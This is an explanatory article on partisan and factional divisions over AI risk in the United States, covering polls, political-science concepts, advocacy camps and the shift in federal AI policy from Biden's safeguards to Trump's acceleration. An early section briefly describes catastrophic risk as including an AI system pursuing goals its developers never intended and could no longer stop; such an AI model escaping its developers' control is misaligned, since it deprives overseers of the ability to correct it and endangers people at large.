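# How political parties and ideological camps divide over AI risk

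## What would it mean for AI risk to become a partisan issue?

An issue is partisan when you can guess someone's view of it from how they vote, as is broadly true of abortion and climate change in the United States. AI risk covers the harms people expect from artificial intelligence, from lost jobs to the end of humanity. Neither the Republicans nor the Democrats have settled on one position yet, and guesses based on how someone votes are still often wrong. How often depends on which harm and which law you ask about.

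President Donald Trump, a Republican, favours acceleration, the policy of building AI faster and with few legal limits. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, as Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Trump can still veto any federal AI bill, as Revell noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Until his term ends in January 2029, a federal AI law needs either his assent or many Republican votes, and both get harder to win if the parties become less willing to compromise on AI.

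### The dangers people have in mind

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale, with extinction as the extreme case. Terrorists or a hostile government could use an AI system to design a weapon, or a system could pursue goals its developers never intended and they could no longer stop it. The worry is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Basu reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) that by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were themselves calling for a slower pace.

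Other worries concern everyday life. Employers may replace staff with software. A program that screens job applicants or loan requests may treat some groups worse than others, often because it learned from past decisions that did the same. Parents fear what a chatbot may say to a lonely child. A few companies own the leading models, and critics on both the left and the right dislike the wealth and political influence that come with them. The models run in data centers, huge buildings that use a lot of electricity, and people who live nearby object to the buildings and to higher power bills.

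Another risk is defeat by a rival state, nearly always China, and the proposed remedy is to build more AI sooner. Trump argues that China would gain the most from a slowdown, and he sums up the stakes as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (Roytburg, 2026).

Even the word "safety" means different things to different groups. In *The AI Factions*, a field guide to these groups, Gage lists preventing extinction, preventing discrimination, and protecting children among its meanings. Many technology investors on the right hear it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep smaller ones out.

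Two people can both tell a pollster that AI worries them and still want opposite laws. Someone who fears China may want data centers approved faster and state rules removed, while someone who fears higher electricity bills may want a local data center stopped. Even people who share a fear can want opposite laws. According to Gage, the campaign groups Fairplay and Encode want the law to make companies check users' ages and take responsibility for children's welfare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, agrees that companies should answer for harm to children but opposes age checks, which it regards as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

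A dispute over the remedy for AI risk can look like a dispute over the danger, and in September 2026 Washington had both. Trump denied the danger, saying the new warnings came from "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow themselves down without Washington's help if they think the work is going too fast, an argument that would hold even if the warnings were true. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said he would hold a vote "if we had the solution".

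Politicians who accepted the danger also disagreed about what the law should do. Basu describes a plan from Republican senator John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* points to a similar pattern among voters, with the two parties equally concerned but divided on regulation.

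### Sorting, polarization, cues and ownership

Partisan sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to match their party. For example, a group of 100 voters might have 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, with 25 in each party wanting strict rules for AI companies. Some voters then change their minds and others switch parties, until 45 Democrats and 5 Republicans want strict rules, with the parties still equal in size. Half the voters still want strict rules, but the partisan gap, the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer, has grown from zero to 80 points.

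Polarization means that two groups' views move further apart. Sorting causes some of it, as in the example, where it moved the average Democrat and the average Republican far apart. Polarization can continue after sorting is complete if Democrats who wanted safety tests come to want a ban and Republicans who disliked the tests come to want no rules at all.

Political scientists disagree about how much room this leaves for compromise. Morris Fiorina of Stanford argues in the Hoover Institution's *The Political Parties Have Sorted* that the American public has sorted without polarizing, and that a political middle remains, though neither party welcomes it. Alan Abramowitz rejected that view in The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013). Fiorina told Stanford News in 2020 that the deep division is among leaders and activists, and largely not among the wider public.

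Party leaders and voters do not divide over AI along the same lines. Trump calls data centers a "Golden Goose", yet Roytburg cites a survey in which 54% of Republicans opposed having a new one in their community. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), activists from the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, have marched against data centers. People close to the White House disown the marchers. Democratic leaders also disagree with each other. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, ordered a one-year pause on data centers, and a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, wants a longer one.

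Voters may yet follow their party's leaders on AI risk. A party cue is a signal from those leaders that tells supporters which position is theirs, and it is most useful to people who have no time to study the subject. A survey of company reputations that Axios (2026) published in May may show the effect of such a cue. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic doesn't fit that reading well, because its partisan gap was only 1 point even though it had quarrelled openly with the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons. People have also long disagreed about whether leaders change voters' views or voters move to the party that already suits them. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that voters' own choices matter at least as much as leaders' influence.

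Stubager and Slothuus (2013) trace the idea of issue ownership to John Petrocik, who defined it in 1996 as the public's perception that one party is better able to "handle" a problem. Americans tend to trust Republicans on crime and national security and Democrats on education and the environment. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that the parties perform no better on the issues they own, but pass more laws and spend more money on them when in power.

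Neither party has held a consistent lead on AI so far. In mid-September 2026, Republicans led on the issue by two points in a New York Times/Siena poll covered in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 13 points in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In October, 44% of respondents trusted neither party or were unsure, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

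### Executive orders, pre-emption and super PACs

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, but it cannot repeal a state's law, and the next president can cancel it. Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. Roytburg reports that Trump issued an order in June 2026 telling national-security agencies to develop ways to measure how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks.

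States pass their own AI laws, but the Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override them, which is called pre-emption. Congress may set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it, or it may forbid them to go further. A state-law moratorium would bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for a number of years, without necessarily putting a federal rule in their place. The Senate rejected one such proposal 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Gage notes, Trump used an executive order to create a task force that would sue states over their AI laws.

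A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. In practice, it buys advertising for or against them. The post-election edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 elections at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million coming from committees that want light regulation and the rest from committees that want more safeguards. Leading the Future, which is funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, has separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates. So does its rival Public First, which receives money from Anthropic. Donors would have little reason to fund both arms if they thought the parties had already taken opposing sides on AI.

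### The camps

The tech right consists of investors and founders who moved towards the Republican Party around 2024 and favour light regulation of technology. They think regulation protects established companies and helps China, and they want one federal law instead of fifty state laws. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the group's leading voices, calls the development of AI "a moral obligation". The Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence* put this view to voters, and about a third agreed.

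The populist right puts workers, families and national identity ahead of business interests and distrusts large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon are its best-known voices on AI. Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", a society controlled by rich technologists.

Religious conservatives often vote with the populists and share many of their fears, but their concerns start with the family and the moral formation of children. Their proposals include limits on minors' use of chatbots. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that many of them warmly received *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI.

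Libertarians want a small state and free markets, so they oppose both rules on AI developers and government use of AI to watch citizens. The second position gives them allies on the left. Axios reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with them on surveillance in August 2026.

Progressives, the left wing of the Democratic coalition, ask who controls AI and whom it harms. Some come to the subject through concern about discrimination, and others through concern about jobs or monopoly. They disagree about how powerful the technology is. In *The Critics are Right*, a warning to her fellow progressives, Bracy discusses the complaint that parts of the left dismiss AI as "fancy autocomplete". Sanders, by contrast, fears it enough to want a ban.

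National-security hawks, who sit in both parties, judge AI policy mainly by how it affects American power relative to China. They usually want American companies to develop AI quickly. Many also want the government to stop those companies from selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, and they disagree with Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia about this.

AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its developers need binding rules. According to Gage, they also want both parties to take up the issue. They are divided between purists who would shut down frontier development and others who work with or at companies such as Anthropic.

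Justen cautions in *A guide to the AI tribes* that views vary widely within each group, so you can't predict a person's opinions from their label. The camps answer the two basic questions roughly as follows.

| Camp | Is AI dangerous? | Should government act? |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Mostly no; falling behind China is | Only lightly, through one federal law |
| Populist right | Yes, to workers, families and self-rule | Yes, against the large companies |
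| Religious conservatives | Yes, to children and human dignity | Yes, with protection of minors first |
| Libertarians | Less so than a government equipped with it | Rarely, except to limit state surveillance |
| Progressives | Yes, though they disagree about catastrophe | Yes, on jobs, bias and corporate power |
| National-security hawks | Yes, in a rival's hands | Yes, with chip controls, while building faster at home |
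| AI safety advocates | Yes, possibly to everyone | Yes, with binding rules or a halt |

Views on AI risk don't fall along a single line from left to right. When the tech right tried to stop states from regulating AI, Sanders and his fellow progressive Elizabeth Warren opposed the effort, as did Hawley, Bannon and the libertarian-minded senator Rand Paul. Saunders adds a second axis, separating supporters of AI from opponents as well as Democrats from Republicans, so each party has a wing on both sides. This describes the leaders better, though he says it may not fit voters. But it still combines what people expect from AI with how much they want government to regulate it. The tech right and many libertarians both resist regulation, the tech right because it expects AI to do great good and the libertarians because they distrust the regulator. A hawk may support AI and want more government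 involvement than either group.

Politicians who object to the same companies also don't necessarily agree on legislation. Saunders compares Hawley with Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Both attack the power of big technology companies, but Khan went to court against mergers, while Hawley's bills aim to change the companies' legal liability for what users post and to ban TikTok.

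Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, prefers to divide the debate between populists and defenders of institutions, but notes that Trump's December 2025 order did not fit this division because, in Schneier's view, it served economic elites at the expense of consumers. According to The American Conservative, most elected Republicans belong to none of the committed camps. They are pro-business, know little about AI and are open to persuasion. Outside groups are also hard to classify. The American Conservative quotes an adviser to Alliance for a Better Future as a voice of the right's AI skeptics, while Gage lists the group as pro-AI and an ally of the tech right.

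## Do Democrats and Republicans worry about AI differently?

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean toward each party. When Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were.

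The timing gives some idea of why the parties drew level. Democrats' concern stood at 31% in 2021, so most of its rise came while Biden was president and can't have been a reaction to Trump's return. ChatGPT, which introduced most people to this technology, came out between 2021 and 2023. Republican concern fell later, between 2023 and 2025, which fits Trump's return better. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* suggests that his embrace of AI may be reassuring some of his voters.

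In most 2026 polls, Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies widely by question.

### The gap depends on the question

In Pew's 2025 survey, the partisan gap in general concern about AI was 1 point (51% versus 50%). The gap on regulation was 24 points in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20.

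The Axios reputation scores are the closest figures for trust in a named company. Democrats' and Republicans' scores differ by 12 points for OpenAI and 1 point for Anthropic. Because these are differences in scores, not percentages of people, they can be compared with each other but not with the 24-point gap in Annenberg's survey.

More than half of Republicans joined the Democrats in answering "too little", so a wide gap doesn't mean the parties want opposite things. The same respondents split much further when a question named politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he has, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

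Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026, and asked them to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public interest first. They disagreed on foreign policy, with about six in ten Democrats wanting the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and about six in ten Republicans wanting it to act alone.

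The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Most people in both parties want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competition with countries like China, and Democrats to environmental harm.

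Two other surveys found much smaller differences. In a YouGov (2026) survey conducted from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about 85% of each party considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. That figure combines the answers "somewhat", "mostly" and "very", so it could hide a difference in how strongly the two parties feel.

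| Answer | Source and date of survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | 85.2% | 84.2% | 1 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| The public interest should come before innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
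| AI will harm my career opportunities and wages | Axios, May 2026 | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| I worry about losing my job or hours to AI (employed people only) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
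| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Democrats and Republicans tend to differ little in their general worry about AI and in their support for aims that hardly anyone opposes. The gaps are larger when a question involves something the parties already fight about, such as regulation, foreign cooperation or Trump himself. Part of the partisan difference over AI may therefore reflect an older disagreement about government.

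Chance could explain the smallest gaps. If about 400 of Fox's respondents belonged to each party, sampling error could move the 6-point gap by five or six points in either direction, but it couldn't produce a 24-point gap.

The two figures on the speed of AI are harder to reconcile, since YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question. Most of the difference is among Republicans. Around the start of June, 66% of them said "too quickly", but only 54% did in late September. Between the two polls, the leaders of the AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it, so some Republicans may have followed him. But the difference could also come from the pollsters' methods, since AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov surveys online volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. Until one of them repeats its own question, this is weak evidence that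 Republicans changed their minds.

### Fear of extinction

Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was similar among liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%). By September 2026, it was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

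Conservatives went from 3 points more worried than liberals to 17 points less worried, because liberals' worry rose while conservatives' views hardly changed. If Trump's dismissal of the danger affected conservatives, it kept their worry from rising as liberals' did. Liberals and conservatives overlap heavily with Democrats and Republicans, but they aren't the same groups. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports that in March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

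Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a much higher figure than YouGov's. Wording probably explains much of the difference, since people can accept that something could potentially threaten survival without fearing that it will end the human race. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

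Few people let this fear guide their vote. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Voters hold these opinions loosely, so party leaders have plenty of room to change them.

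### Wording and sponsors

The result of a poll on which party would handle AI better can depend on the answers it offers. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters in early March and let them reject both parties. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 33% did so and another 24% saw little difference between the two. The Republicans got 20% and the Democrats 19%, according to The Greek Courier (2026), which reprinted NBC's account. Similarly, 39% trusted neither party in AP-NORC's September poll.

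Campaign groups pay for many of the polls on AI and choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute aims to persuade policymakers and the public that superintelligence needs oversight. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten closely fought House districts and 3,969 in eight states, most with competitive Senate races. In both samples, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 8% or fewer preferred no regulation. The word "guardrails" is appealing, but it doesn't specify a rule or its cost.

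Quinnipiac, which has no position to promote, asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. So the broad support for safeguards doesn't depend on campaigners' wording, though the size of a particular majority may.

Sponsors with very different politics have all commissioned surveys:

- Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes from a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for it between September 29 and October 5, 2025.
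- The conservative Institute for Family Studies, a critic of pre-emption, polled voters on the subject in June, September and November 2025, with samples of 1,000 to 2,000. Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes the opposition it found as overwhelming and bipartisan.
- The Heartland Institute, which argues for free markets, sponsored a survey of 1,067 likely voters in spring 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the share who were concerned as 72%.

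Heartland is a free-market group with no obvious interest in finding alarm about a growing industry, so its result makes it less likely that campaigners invented the general worry. Figures on specific laws deserve more suspicion. In its headlines, the family institute reported that respondents favored "safeguards" by 9 to 1 but opposed pre-emption, a narrower question, by only 3 to 1.

### What predicts worry besides party

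Republicans are on average older and more religious than Democrats, so a gap between the parties could be due to age, religion or another trait rather than party itself. Researchers separate these influences with regression, which estimates how much each trait matters while holding the others constant.

Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies online, modeled people's concern about AI using data from October 2025. It found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Being a woman and being spiritual had noticeable but modest effects. The whole model explained only 8% of the variation in concern, so knowing someone's politics, sex and beliefs would barely improve a guess about how much they worry.

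A larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement rose with age, education, income, knowledge of AI and the belief that AI is risky. Gender, occupation, political ideology and trust in government had no significant effect.

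They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and international or national rules, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices. People chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People on the left and the right chose in much the same way.

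The main results pool seven countries, and "left" and "right" mean different things in China and the United States, so these results don't show that ideology is irrelevant in the United States. Studies of single countries have found that politics influences views of AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. In Britain, the National Centre for Social Research's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also concludes that political orientation shapes how people see AI.

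Studies disagree about trust in government as well. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg may come partly from the questions, because agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is a much weaker position than supporting a ban.

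In the United States, trust in government also depends on who runs it. Biden was president when Bullock's respondents answered. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they did. Only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 54% of Democrats. Republicans are also the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026), though only 27% of all Americans do. A study that finds an effect of trust may therefore partly be measuring the effect of party.

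Age has no single effect either. Young people are often more pessimistic about AI. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Gallup found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who trust businesses with AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year. But when Fox asked whether it was urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, 69% of voters under 30 said it was, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Young people seem surer that they dislike AI than that they want the federal government to deal with it.

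Religion is linked to views on how governments should handle AI systems that might have feelings or experiences of their own. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them. These results don't show whether religious people fear job losses or extinction more than others do.

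The evidence on how AI use relates to people's views of AI is just as mixed. In a 2023 survey, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by contrast, heavier users in the general public were more favourable to developing systems with experiences of their own. These are correlations, so it isn't clear whether using AI changes people's views or people with certain views are drawn to it. Political differences in AI use could also contribute to these correlations. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly by March 2026, compared with 18% of very liberal ones.

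A difference in knowledge probably can't explain the partisan gap. When the Program for Public Consultation (2025) asked people how much they had read or heard about recent developments in AI, 73% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats answered "a lot" or "some", compared with 53% of independents.

### Who wins and who loses

Economic expectations may link views of AI to party more than general unease does. Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who gains and who loses from AI. They examined what they call causal theories, such as whether AI replaces workers' skills or makes those skills more valuable, and whether it helps or harms consumers.

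The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similarities in their answers to a set of questions, without first dividing them into Democrats and Republicans. They found that a significant portion of the public sees AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers. These people tend to support policies that delay job losses. The more optimistic respondents prefer to help workers adapt through measures such as retraining, financial assistance and funding for higher education, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

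These beliefs line up with existing party divisions, so Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit them. This is compatible with Clearer Thinking's finding that politics has no significant effect on concern, because the two studies measured different things. A conservative and a liberal may be equally uneasy about AI and still disagree about whether the market will find new work for people who lose their jobs. Left and right were arguing about that long before AI. The survey doesn't show which belief came first, and some people may have taken their view of AI's winners and losers from the party they already supported.

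### Do people's values decide what they fear?

In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people's fears reflect the kind of society they want to live in. If so, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) points out, a person's worries about quite different hazards should rise and fall together, because they come from the same worldview. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed cultural cognition, a version of this idea that psychologists could test. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, he calls it only one of several competing ways to interpret Douglas and Wildavsky.

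The theory of cultural cognition sorts values along two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to communitarianism, the belief that society should put collective needs first. Suppose scientists warn about the emissions of a profitable industry. An individualist who admires business has a reason to doubt them, since accepting the warning would justify new rules and might put him at odds with his friends. An egalitarian who already resents the industry has a reason to believe them. Both can be honest and still end up with different views of the facts, because they find different experts credible.

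The theory predicts that egalitarians will see more danger in AI than individualists will. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues tested the role of values by surveying 3,524 American adults (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2022). They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were all important influences on attitudes to AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen similarly found that concern about AI varied with trust in science and with whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation (*Trust, experience, and innovation*, 2025).

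Pew's trend fits the theory poorly. People's basic values change slowly, and Republicans are on average more individualistic and less egalitarian than Democrats, so Democrats should have been more worried from the start. Instead, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to be worried in 2021 and remained less likely in 2023.

A defender of cultural cognition could reply that people must first learn what an issue stands for. A few years ago, AI may have stood for Silicon Valley, which many conservatives regarded as hostile to them. Since Trump's return, it has come to stand for business, national strength and the president's programme. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios that its respondents had long placed big technology companies on the left, and that almost all the AI firms had since "shifted to the right". This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory much less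 useful for prediction. If values matter only after politicians and the media have given AI a political meaning, cultural cognition is hard to distinguish from voters following party cues.

The theory also predicts that people will trust messengers who share their values. The research firm Engagious tested a message telling people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of it (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Musk has been one of the most prominent figures on the American right since 2024, so a shared political side evidently wasn't enough to persuade conservatives, although the test can't separate his effect from that of the other two. Respondents supported all six policies the firm tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.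 Values may therefore affect how people see the danger without determining whether they want rules.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down experts' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and judged 82% incompatible. The share was 37% for employment and 26% for human relationships. On extinction, the speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure.

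According to the theory of cultural cognition, values change what people believe about the facts, so a dispute that sounds like it is only about forecasts could still have begun with values. Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons that speakers gave and make no claim about why they gave them. To test the theory on extinction, researchers would have to measure people's values as well as their forecasts, and then see whether new evidence moves egalitarians and individualists in the same direction.

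## How did US federal policy move from safeguards to acceleration?

Republican voters grew less worried about AI between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, their party's leaders promised to remove the federal government's AI safeguards, won the presidency and kept the promise. Joe Biden's administration had created most of those safeguards between October 2022 and October 2023 without asking Congress for a law, which made them easy to cancel.

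### Biden's programme

The White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Under its principles, automated systems that affect people's rights or access to services should work safely, avoid discrimination and protect personal data. People should know when a system is helping to decide something about them and why it reached its result, and they should be able to deal with a person instead. A bank that followed the Blueprint would test its loan software for racial bias and let rejected applicants ask an employee to review the decision. The Blueprint was not legally binding, and it had little to do with catastrophic risk.

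In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. Other promises were to share information about risks, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and study bias and privacy. Eight more companies joined in September. No AI law required the companies to keep these promises, although the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that misleads its customers.

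Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It legally required any company training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the Commerce Department its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. The company also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm, but the order gave officials no power to block a release. The threshold was about five times the estimated total for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

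Most of the order dealt with other things. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers who use AI to manage or monitor staff. Other departments had to advise landlords, federal contractors and benefit offices on how to keep software from discriminating. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that did not meet its standards.

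Biden's officials saw these as versions of the same problem, that organisations were using powerful systems before anyone had checked them. Testing, disclosure and monitoring could address the risks of a hiring program as well as those of a model that might help someone design a virus. Combining them also gave civil-rights groups, unions and AI safety advocates a reason to defend the same order, but it tied a narrow security rule to policies on race and employment that most Republicans already opposed.

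### What Republicans objected to

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and to stop the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge to cancel the order. It called the order dangerous, said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and offered instead "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

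Other Republicans made a legal case. At a March 2024 House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", critics argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in an emergency, not to make software companies report on their research. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and former senator Phil Gramm wanted the federal government to treat AI as the Clinton administration had treated the early internet, with few rules and a lot of room for private investment.

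These objections didn't extend to all federal AI policy. In his first term, Trump had signed two AI orders, one of which directed agencies to use the technology in ways the public could trust. But even a narrower Biden order might not have survived, because Republicans attacked the reporting duty as well as the provisions on discrimination.

### Why investors and founders changed sides

Marc Andreessen had supported Democrats for much of his career. He and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and explained why on a podcast. They feared that AI rules would burden small companies with paperwork that only Google or Microsoft could afford. They also complained that Biden's regulators were suing cryptocurrency companies without first writing clear rules, and their firm had raised more than $7 billion to invest in crypto.

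Tax mattered at least as much. Biden had proposed a minimum tax of 25% on people worth more than $100 million, which would have counted gains on shares they had not sold. A founder whose wealth is stock in a private company could owe the tax without having the cash to pay it. Investors also disliked Biden's antitrust policy, because they often make their money when a large company buys a start-up, and Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission was challenging such purchases.

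Andreessen later gave a more dramatic reason. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said officials had told him in meetings that spring that the government would let only two or three large companies develop AI. Biden's order contained no such plan, and it told agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. Officials may have said more in private than they put in writing, but Andreessen's account is the recollection of an interested party.

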